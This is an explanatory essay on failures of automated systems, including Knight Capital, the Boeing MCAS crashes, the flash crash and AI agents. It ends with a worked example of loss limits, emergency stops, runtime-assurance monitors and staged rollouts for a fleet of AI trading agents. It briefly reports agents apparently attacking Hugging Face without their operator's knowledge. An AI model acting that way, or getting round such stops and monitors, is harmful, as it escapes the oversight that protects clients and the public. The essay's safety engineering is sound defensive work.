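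Too little time for the human backup to respond is the obvious explanation in Tempe, and it contributed to the Boeing crashes, where the safety assessment allowed pilots three seconds. It explains little in the other cases. Knight's staff and Citigroup's trader had warnings before any harm began, and Waymo had hours, but they all lacked clear information. In the attack by OpenAI's agents, nobody was watching for the right thing.

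Knight and CrowdStrike both released a change without checking its results in use. Boeing similarly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the stabilizer at low speed but kept the old hazard rating. No comparable release preceded the flash crash or Citigroup's error, and at Amazon, unlucky timing triggered a defect that was already in place. Waymo's trouble came partly from keeping an early rule on asking for confirmation at dark traffic lights after its fleet had outgrown it.

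None of the five causes appears in every case, though the Boeing crashes involved four of them. The labels are broad enough that almost any failure would fit at least one, particularly since they were chosen after the failures. A stricter test is whether the harm would still have happened without a given cause. By that test, reliance on one sensor was probably decisive in both Boeing crashes, and the unchecked release was decisive at Knight.

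### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have expected failures like these. He developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and published a book on it in 1984. The theory depends on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see or understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time or slack to contain the effects. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident however hard people try to prevent one. He thought that such a system perhaps should not exist if the accident could be catastrophic.

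He also doubted that more safeguards would help, because each one adds parts that can interact. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) give an example in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Amazon's outage fits the theory well. Amazon ran several copies of the Enactor for safety, and two copies that would have been harmless separately interacted to cause the accident. Other services depended so closely on the database that they failed too before engineers had found the first failure. Customers with copies of their data in other regions did better, which supports Perrow's preferred remedy of dividing a system into modules so that a failure in one does not spread.

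The Boeing crashes fit the idea of a "normal accident" less well, although the pilots did face events they could not readily understand. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves the term for cases where everyone tries very hard to be safe and two or more failures interact unexpectedly. On Lion Air 610, one false reading was enough to set off MCAS, and Boeing's engineers had considered repeated activations beforehand.

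Perrow applied the definition strictly. He excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima because he blamed management failures for them. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (Perrow, 2010), he excluded the 2008 financial crisis too, because key people knew what risks they were taking. This strictness keeps out bad examples, but it means the theory explains fewer accidents. It would probably also exclude the Knight and Uber failures, because Knight lacked procedures and Uber's supervision was lax.

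The flash crash is harder to classify. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* takes a position close to Perrow's. It argues that the crash was no fluke and that markets follow the same principle as earthquakes and avalanches, in which a small disturbance can have an extreme effect. That may be right about how crashes begin, but if a five-second pause really did reverse the fall in price, a small design feature can still limit how far a crash goes.

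The theory's predictions are its weakest part. Perrow placed industries on a chart of complexity and coupling. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the most dangerous corner, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining and many manufacturing plants are in safer areas but have worse records. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's coupling partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

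Two aircraft, or two nuclear plants, can also have very different designs. This is a bigger problem for the chart than for the concepts of complexity and coupling. Those concepts still describe what went wrong at Amazon, and an engineer can reduce either complexity or coupling in a particular system without knowing where its industry belongs on the chart.

### Leveson and accidents as failures of control

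Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the term "safety constraint" for a requirement that a system must never do something. For example, the power to a high-voltage cabinet must never be on while its door is open. In her approach, accidents happen when designers, managers or regulators fail to impose or enforce the right constraints.

A person or program that controls a process also needs an accurate model of the process's current state. A person keeps this model in their head, while a program has it in its data and assumptions. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When its landing legs unfolded, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signal as evidence of touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs, engines and software all worked as specified, but the spacecraft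 crashed.

Safety is different from reliability. A reliable part does what its specification requires, but a set of reliable parts can still be dangerous together. The distinction applies to the Boeing crashes, because MCAS did what its designers had specified when it received a high reading. According to the final report on Lion Air 610, as quoted by Rose (2024), MCAS's dependence on one sensor met all the certification requirements.

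In Leveson's terms, the MAX's missing constraint would be that automatic trim must never exceed what pilots can overcome with the column. The wrong models would be that MCAS operated as if the pilots had fully reversed its last movement, and that Boeing assumed they would recognise the problem quickly. An international panel of aviation authorities, also quoted by Rose, found that adding MCAS had invalidated earlier assumptions about how crews would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading. Boeing's later changes added the constraint and removed the dependence on one sensor. They used a second sensor that the aircraft already had, so the safeguard added little complexity.

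Amazon's system lacked a constraint against deleting a plan in use, and the delayed Enactor's model was out of date. Leveson's approach leads to a specific repair, and Perrow's explains why nobody had thought of it. The two accounts conflict only over whether more work on the design is worthwhile.

Leveson has the better answer for most of the cases in the table. Perrow was right that duplicate parts offer little protection against a design error, but engineers can also remove the hazard, separate parts of the system or block a dangerous action, all without foreseeing every cause. Dulac and colleagues note that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting all the ways it might sink. Similarly, the automatic stop in the flash crash responded to the size of the next price jump, and the one in the Cruise crash responded to a mismatch between wheels. Neither required anyone to know what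 had gone wrong.

With hindsight, an investigator can name a constraint that would have prevented any accident, so a neat explanation of thirteen old failures is weak evidence for the method. Finding such constraints before an accident, at a cost that companies would pay, would be stronger evidence. Leveson and colleagues report applying the method to NASA's plans for returning to the Moon. In a simulation, pressure to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent and made the design much less safe, but this result depends on the model and was not observed at NASA.

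### The high-reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others answered Perrow by studying organisations that seemed to avoid accidents despite doing dangerous work, including American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations looked for small signs of failure, learned from them and had people check one another's work. In a crisis, decisions moved to the people who knew the job best. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing.

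Leveson and colleagues reply that these systems were not tightly coupled. Controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors, so there is usually time to correct a mistake before it matters. The organisations also used well-understood technology that changed slowly. A trading firm that installs new algorithms every few weeks can't do the same, but it can adopt their habit of investigating small failures, which might have helped Knight after its accident with test data in 2011.

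The evidence on front-line judgement is mixed. Improvising saved the Lion Air flight from Denpasar but made matters worse at Knight. Leveson and colleagues observe that the information needed to judge whether departing from procedure is wise often becomes available only afterwards.

Their explanation of the carrier rule is more useful for automated systems. A junior sailor can safely have the power to abort a landing because aborting almost always leads to a safe state, and the sailor cannot order a dangerous landing. But at a busy airport, an aircraft that abandons its landing can come close to another taking off on a crossing runway. A robotaxi that stops on a crowded ring road also creates a new danger.

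### Why the cases give no failure rate

The table contains only failures because investigators write about failures. Suppose 90 of 100 trading firms use one price feed and the other ten use two. If ten firms fail for reasons unrelated to their feeds, about nine of them will have a single feed. Someone who studied only those ten might blame the single feed, and would have to look at the firms that had not failed to discover the mistake.

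The high-reliability researchers had the opposite problem, because they chose organisations with good records. Leveson and colleagues object that this can't establish which practices produced the record, since other organisations may have followed the same practices and still had accidents. Roberts suggested calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues answer that almost any hazardous operation could fail at any second, so even one with daily accidents might qualify. They recommend counting accidents per unit of a particular activity, such as per landing, over a common period.

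Few of the cases have figures like that. Boeing's count of false stall warnings over 240 million flight hours is one of the better ones, but it covers only the sensor, not MCAS as a whole. The flight from Denpasar shows how easily useful cases can be lost, since the fault might never have become public if the next crew had also coped.

The available accounts also had different purposes. The SEC had to establish which rules Knight had broken, so its order concentrates on missing controls. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) argues that engineers should not treat the order as a post-mortem, which is supposed to explain how an event happened. Amazon, CrowdStrike and Waymo had detailed knowledge of their own failures, but they also had customers and regulators to reassure. Some of the causes that the failures appear to share may therefore reflect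 what each author was looking for.

### Cancelled trades and lost lives

Exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash, but no one could undo the deaths in Tempe or on the two Boeing flights. If people can easily reverse a harm, it may be reasonable to let a system act and correct its rare mistakes afterward. Otherwise, the safeguard has to act earlier, even if that means more false alarms.

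The flash crash is a limited model for worse disasters because share prices rebounded in less than half an hour. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses it as a precedent for a gradual loss of human control over AI, because automated trading spread over years and then failed within minutes. The comparison fairly describes how dependence builds up, but a permanent loss of control would be dangerous precisely because there would be no rebound.

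Even in finance, the damage can only be partly reversed. Knight absorbed most of its loss, and there is no report that the owners of SK Hynix contracts got their positions back.

### Who could pause a war?

An exchange can pause all its trading because every order passes through its systems. No one can pause all traffic on the roads. Waymo can suspend its own cars and California can suspend a company's permit, but neither can stop all the traffic around a stalled robotaxi. On the internet, Hugging Face could see an attack but did not know who was behind it, and OpenAI, which controlled the agents, was unaware of what they had done. Finance has similar gaps, since the pause in E-mini trading in 2010 did not stop trading in shares.

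Foreign Policy (2018) warned of a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to one another faster than people can intervene, and noted that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes an arms treaty that would require every military AI system to include one. The breaker would measure escalation by factors such as the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If fighting escalated too quickly, autonomous weapons and AI systems that advise commanders would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

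The proposal acknowledges that combat has no central control and would try to make up for that with a treaty. But besides its authority, the exchange has one set of prices that everyone accepts, and it can see whether trading has stopped. Two armies would count attacks differently, each would have reason to distort the count, and neither could easily confirm within seconds that the other's weapons had paused. The proposal cites the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. Inspectors can look for banned chemicals over weeks, whereas a change in a weapon's software may leave nothing to see from outside.

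A shared threshold would also change how each side fights. Suppose the breaker trips after 100 strikes in an hour. If one side launches 70 at once, the other can answer with only 30 before both must stop. As the total approaches 100, each side has a reason to launch whatever it has ready, much as Chinese investors rushed to sell in 2016 before trading was halted.

The paper acknowledges that a breaker could favour an aggressor, and suggests measures to detect subtler aggression and let defenders respond in proportion. But both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves, so both could use this exception to keep fighting. The paper would accept some short-term defeats for defenders to avoid a wider war, but a government that expected to be attacked probably would not.

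A country can restrain its own weapons without anyone's agreement. Defense One (2015) proposed a "human circuit breaker", a person who can stop an autonomous system that starts to fail. Its model was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a missile warning was false and decided not to alert his superiors. Petrov could prevent harm by waiting, because the warning went no further unless he passed it on, whereas the operator of the Uber car in Tempe had to act in time to stop it. A weapon that needed fresh approval after a fixed number of shots would put its operator closer to Petrov's position. This requirement would not stop the enemy's weapons, which is the main reason a military might refuse to adopt it.

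## How to set limits and stops for a fast system: a worked example

A company can restrain its own automated systems without a treaty, as long as it sets the limits before anything goes wrong. This example uses an imaginary investment firm that runs 1,000 automated agents, each trading shares for one client under a plan the client has approved. All their orders reach the market through one gateway. The firm's results are calculated from assumed figures, except for two ratios taken from Knight Capital's losses in 2012.

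### A loss limit that leaves time to stop

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If the fleet could lose money equally fast at its worst, and the firm could survive a loss of $5 million, the firm has 30 seconds to stop the fleet. It would lose $50 million if a person took five minutes to notice the fault and stop the fleet, but about $170,000 if a program did so in one second.

The program can't wait until the loss reaches $5 million, because the loss keeps growing while the stop takes effect. The firm's loss figures may also be out of date. The limit has to allow for both:

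loss limit = acceptable loss − worst rate of loss × (delay in the figures + time to stop)

If the figures are ten seconds old and the stop takes one second, the firm must set aside 11 seconds of losses, or $1.8 million. That leaves a limit of about $3.2 million. If a person needs five minutes to stop the system, the formula gives a negative number, so no limit would be low enough. A person could be the main stop only if the firm kept its worst rate of loss below $1 million a minute, for example by capping how much the agents can trade.

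Car makers do a similar calculation for ISO 26262's fault tolerant time interval, within which a car must detect a fault and react to it. They calculate this interval as if no safety mechanism were acting, according to the engineering blog nvdungx. Another blog post, *FTTI* (2024), gives the example of 500 milliseconds for a car that accelerates when it shouldn't.

Suppose the car's software checks for that fault every 100 milliseconds and waits for three bad readings in a row, to avoid reacting to a stray signal. Detection can then take 300 milliseconds, which leaves 200 to cut the engine's power. Requiring five bad readings would use up the whole interval. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard calls for engineers to divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how.

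In the fleet, detection and reaction take 11 of the 30 seconds, so the worst fault can run for 19 seconds before it reaches the limit.

A trading loss is hard to measure directly because the firm doesn't know its final size until it has closed out the unwanted positions. Knight lost about 7 cents for every dollar of shares it had wrongly bought or sold. At that ratio, a loss limit of $3.2 million corresponds to about $45 million of trades outside the clients' plans, a total the firm can count immediately. The loss per dollar could be much higher in a falling market, so a cautious firm would set the trade limit lower.

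The count should include orders that have not yet traded. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that left out their outstanding orders. If the fleet has $30 million of unplanned trades and another $30 million of unplanned orders waiting, it could exceed its limit without sending another order.

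### False stops and missed faults

A milder fault could take much longer to reach the limit. Suppose a bug makes the fleet send 2,500 extra orders a minute, and each loses $100. The firm would then lose $250,000 a minute, so the fault could run for almost 13 minutes before the limit stopped it. An alarm on the number of orders could catch it sooner.

On an ordinary day, the agents send an average of 10,000 orders a minute. The count follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500, so it is between 9,500 and 10,500 in about two-thirds of minutes. During the fault, the average rises to 12,500 with the same standard deviation. The firm checks the count every minute, about 100,000 times a year. The fault occurs five times a year.

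Assume too that each false stop costs $20,000 in missed trades.

| Threshold, orders a minute | False stops a year | Faults missed at the first check, out of 5 | Yearly cost of false stops and late detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,500 | 135 | 0.1 | $2.7 million |
| 12,000 | 3 | 0.8 | $0.3 million |
| 12,500 | 0.03 | 2.5 | $1.3 million |

The lowest threshold catches nearly every fault at the first check and triggers a false stop in only about one ordinary minute in 740. But ordinary minutes are so much more common than faults that only one stop in 29 is real. Staff used to that many false stops would probably restart the fleet without looking for a cause. The middle threshold is the cheapest of the three, even if the firm has one fault a year instead of five.

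These results depend heavily on the bell curve. Real order volumes can double on a day of major news, and a fixed threshold would then stop the fleet when clients most need to trade. Comparing the fleet's orders with the volume of the whole market would help, but the fleet's own trades are part of that volume. The selling program in the flash crash had the same weakness. The firm should test its threshold on several years of past orders, including the most extreme days, before using it to stop the fleet.

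The right balance also depends on what the stop interrupts. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, compare an elevator with a fighter aircraft. Elevator doors that reopen for no reason are a small nuisance, and people can usually take the stairs, but doors that close on someone can injure them. In a fighter, an unnecessary automatic manoeuvre can ruin a mission, so its designers have to keep false alarms very rare.

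### Three kinds of stop

Once an alarm goes off, the firm needs to know what "stop" means. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which also work as a guide for software.

| Category | In a machine | In the trading fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power immediately | Reject new orders and cancel waiting ones |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Complete half-finished hedges, then disconnect |
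| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Stop trading but stay connected |

A machine can keep moving after its power is cut, so cutting the power may not be the safest way to stop it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts down. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm can also leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path.

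A controlled stop needs a time limit in case the control has failed. The *Product manual* for the IRC5 robot controller describes a category 1 stop in which the motors brake the robot and the controller removes power after about one second. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 and must override every other function, as the motor maker JVL explains in its summary of the standard. Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies because the machine still has power and can move.

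A half-finished trade is the fleet's equivalent of coasting. Suppose that at any moment 50 agents have each bought $200,000 of shares but not yet sold the futures that offset the risk. An immediate stop would leave the clients with $10 million of unprotected shares, and a 1 per cent fall in the market would then cost them $100,000.

A controlled 20-second stop could complete those hedges. But if the agents completed them during the worst fault, they could lose another $3.3 million in that time, bringing the total loss to over $8 million. It would be safer for the gateway to cut the agents off immediately and let a separate, simpler program finish the hedges.

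### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. A complex controller runs the system most of the time, while a simple one, which engineers have checked much more thoroughly, stands ready to take over. Between them is a monitor that goes through four steps whenever the complex controller issues a command:

1. Predict the state of the system after the command.
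2. Work out whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there.
3. If it could, let the command through unchanged.
4. If not, block the command and switch to the simple controller.

The second step is the important one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. If the backup is full braking, the condition for safety is:

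speed² ÷ (2 × braking) ≤ distance to the wall

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 8 metres per second each second needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car may travel another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to act with at least 27 metres left.

In the fleet, the monitor at the gateway would add each proposed order to the trades and orders already outside the plans. If the total went over $45 million, the monitor would reject the order, cut off the agents and start the simple program. Because every order passes through the gateway, the monitor can keep its own count instead of using figures that are ten seconds old.

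This approach suits AI agents well because the monitor doesn't depend on how an agent makes decisions. Engineers can replace the agent without rechecking the monitor, as long as the agent trades in the same markets and the same limits still make sense. The version with an outright switch is called the Simplex architecture. Other versions adjust a command just enough to make it safe, which is smoother but takes more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favors Simplex where computing power and time are limited.

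If the system returns to the complex controller as soon as the danger seems to have passed, it can keep switching between that controller and the simple one. Amazon's health checks caused a similar problem by repeatedly removing working equipment and putting it back. A "latched" design avoids this by staying with the simple controller until a separate release condition is met. For the fleet, that condition should be a person's approval, given only after the cause has been found.

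Runtime assurance depends on accurate predictions from the monitor. Engineers can measure how hard a car brakes, but no one can be sure of finding buyers at a reasonable price in a market crash. The closing program might therefore lose far more than 7 cents on the dollar in the conditions that triggered it. The monitor can also fail, and it adds cost and gives hackers another way in. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller could do the whole job.

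### Pulling up before the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has been a hard test of runtime assurance in American F-16 fighters. The pilot is the complex controller in this case. Software compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would hit the ground, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

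In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He couldn't respond to the cockpit's voice warning or to his instructor, who shouted over the radio three times. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over around the third shout and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been falling at more than 900 feet a second, so a recovery that began about three seconds later would probably have been too late.

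Warnings can't help an unconscious pilot. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011) that reducing accidents much further would require systems that take control of the aircraft.

Auto GCAS was designed first to do no harm, second to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only third to prevent collisions. The system does not act during landing or refuelling, or when a part it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. By contrast, MCAS on the 737 MAX acted on a failed sensor's reading and disabled the pilots' most natural way of interrupting it.

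The designers also needed to know how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground. By then an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so an automatic recovery is unlikely to be a nuisance. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

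The system then made more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in flight tests in 2010, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Engineers later adjusted the predictions and safety margins to increase protection and reduce nuisance recoveries. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a final test flight over the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check for unwarranted recoveries at low level.

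The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014. Air Force Materiel Command reported that, before then, the service had lost 87 F-16s and 69 lives to the kind of ground collision the system is meant to prevent. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the figures at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths from such collisions.

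Those organisations developed the system together, so they have an interest in its success. Some of the pilots they count might have recovered by themselves. Confirming the 98 per cent figure would require a count of the crashes that Auto GCAS failed to prevent, which the totals don't include. Still, the 2016 case is convincing because the pilot was unconscious when the recovery began. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

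### Twenty times the usual questions

The trading agents also send requests for help to staff, for instance when a price looks wrong. On an ordinary day they send 60 an hour. Four people answer them, and each answer takes two minutes on average, so the team can handle 120 an hour, twice the ordinary load. If requests arrive at random, Erlang C, the standard formula for such queues, gives an average wait of about ten seconds.

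Now suppose a data feed fails and requests rise twentyfold, to 20 a minute. Staff can still answer only two a minute, so the queue at first grows by 18 a minute. It then grows more slowly, because an agent that is already waiting doesn't ask again. After t minutes, the number waiting is about:

900 × (1 − e^(−t/50))

| Minutes since the surge began | Agents waiting | Wait for the next agent to join |
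|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 30 | 410 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 60 | 630 | 5 hours 15 minutes |

If nothing changes, the queue levels off with 900 agents waiting, nine-tenths of the fleet. Waymo's remote staff faced the same kind of overload in the San Francisco blackout. Doubling the team to eight would barely help. Keeping up would take 40 people, who would each be busy only 5 per cent of the time on an ordinary day.

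A cheaper solution is to give each agent something safe to do when nobody answers. After waiting a minute, the agent could cancel the order it asked about and continue with the rest of the client's plan. The software could also group identical questions so that one answer serves hundreds of agents. That would clear the queue quickly, but a wrong answer would reach all of them, so staff should try each answer on a few agents first.

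The queue can also serve as an alarm. In the surge, 20 agents would be waiting after little more than a minute, whereas on an ordinary day the queue would almost never get that long. When the queue reaches 20, the firm could pause all activity that might need human help, while only 2 per cent of the fleet is stuck.

### Releasing an update to ten agents first

The firm can reduce its exposure further by releasing updates to the agents in stages. If a bad update causes the worst fault in every agent that receives it, each one loses $10,000 a minute. The table compares an immediate release to all 1,000 agents with the two earlier stages of a staged release. In each case, the automatic limit has failed and a person takes five minutes to stop the agents.

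| Agents with the update | Loss a minute | Loss after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100,000 | $0.5 million |
| 100 | $1 million | $5 million |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $50 million |

With ten agents, the time budget grows from 30 seconds to 50 minutes, which is long enough for a person to be a useful backup. With 100 agents, a five-minute response uses up the whole $5 million. Only the full release depends completely on an automatic stop, and by then the firm has watched the update in use.

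The firm should lower its loss limit for the first group. Ten faulty agents would take more than half an hour to reach the fleet's limit of $3.2 million. With a limit of $32,000, scaled to the size of the group, they would reach it in 19 seconds and lose about $50,000 in all. The lower limit will cause more false stops, since the gains and losses of ten agents cancel out less than those of a thousand, but stopping ten agents for no reason costs the firm very little.

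The fleet's own limit and stop must stay in place after the release. If the update malfunctions only on the last trading day of the month, and the release finishes on the 20th, all 1,000 agents will still fail together.

### Testing the stop itself

A firm can test its stop with timed drills like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants at nuclear plants. Each drill measures the time from the first sign of trouble until the market accepts the last order.

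Twenty successful drills are only limited evidence that a stop is reliable. A stop that fails once in seven attempts still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 20. To rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence, the firm needs about 300 successes in a row. It can run an automatic stop that often on a copy of the fleet, but it would struggle to hold 300 drills with staff. Even the automatic tests provide little evidence about conditions they didn't include.

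The tests should therefore include deliberate faults. Engineers can freeze a price feed, replace a price with −1, or tell an agent to ignore a request to stop. They should also flood the system with orders, because Knight's risk monitor gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy. A monitor that shows figures ten seconds old on a quiet day might fall two minutes behind in a surge, and at the worst rate of loss the firm would lose $20 million during that delay.

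The loss monitor can also stop working. One remedy is for it to send the gateway a signal, called a "heartbeat", every second. If the gateway receives none for three seconds, it rejects all new orders. Auto GCAS instead stays inactive when a part it needs has failed, because a manoeuvre based on bad data could fly the aircraft into the ground. Rejecting orders is usually much safer than such a manoeuvre, although the firm still needs the simple program to deal with half-finished hedges.

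Finally, the stop must not depend on any part of the system it may have to shut down. Suppose the stop command travels through the same message queue as the agents' orders, and the queue handles 1,000 messages a second. If a fault has left 60,000 orders waiting, the command takes a minute to arrive, and the firm loses another $10 million in that time.

Engineers can look for such links by listing everything the stop needs, including its network, login system, power supply and data, and marking what it shares with the fleet. They should then switch off each shared item in a test and try to stop the fleet. The agents should not have permission to change the limits, the monitor or the gateway.

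The test should continue through the restart. If all 1,000 agents restart at once and try to catch up on an hour's missed trades, they may set off the order alarm again or swamp the staff with questions. Restarting ten agents first gives the firm a chance to catch these problems while the losses are still small.
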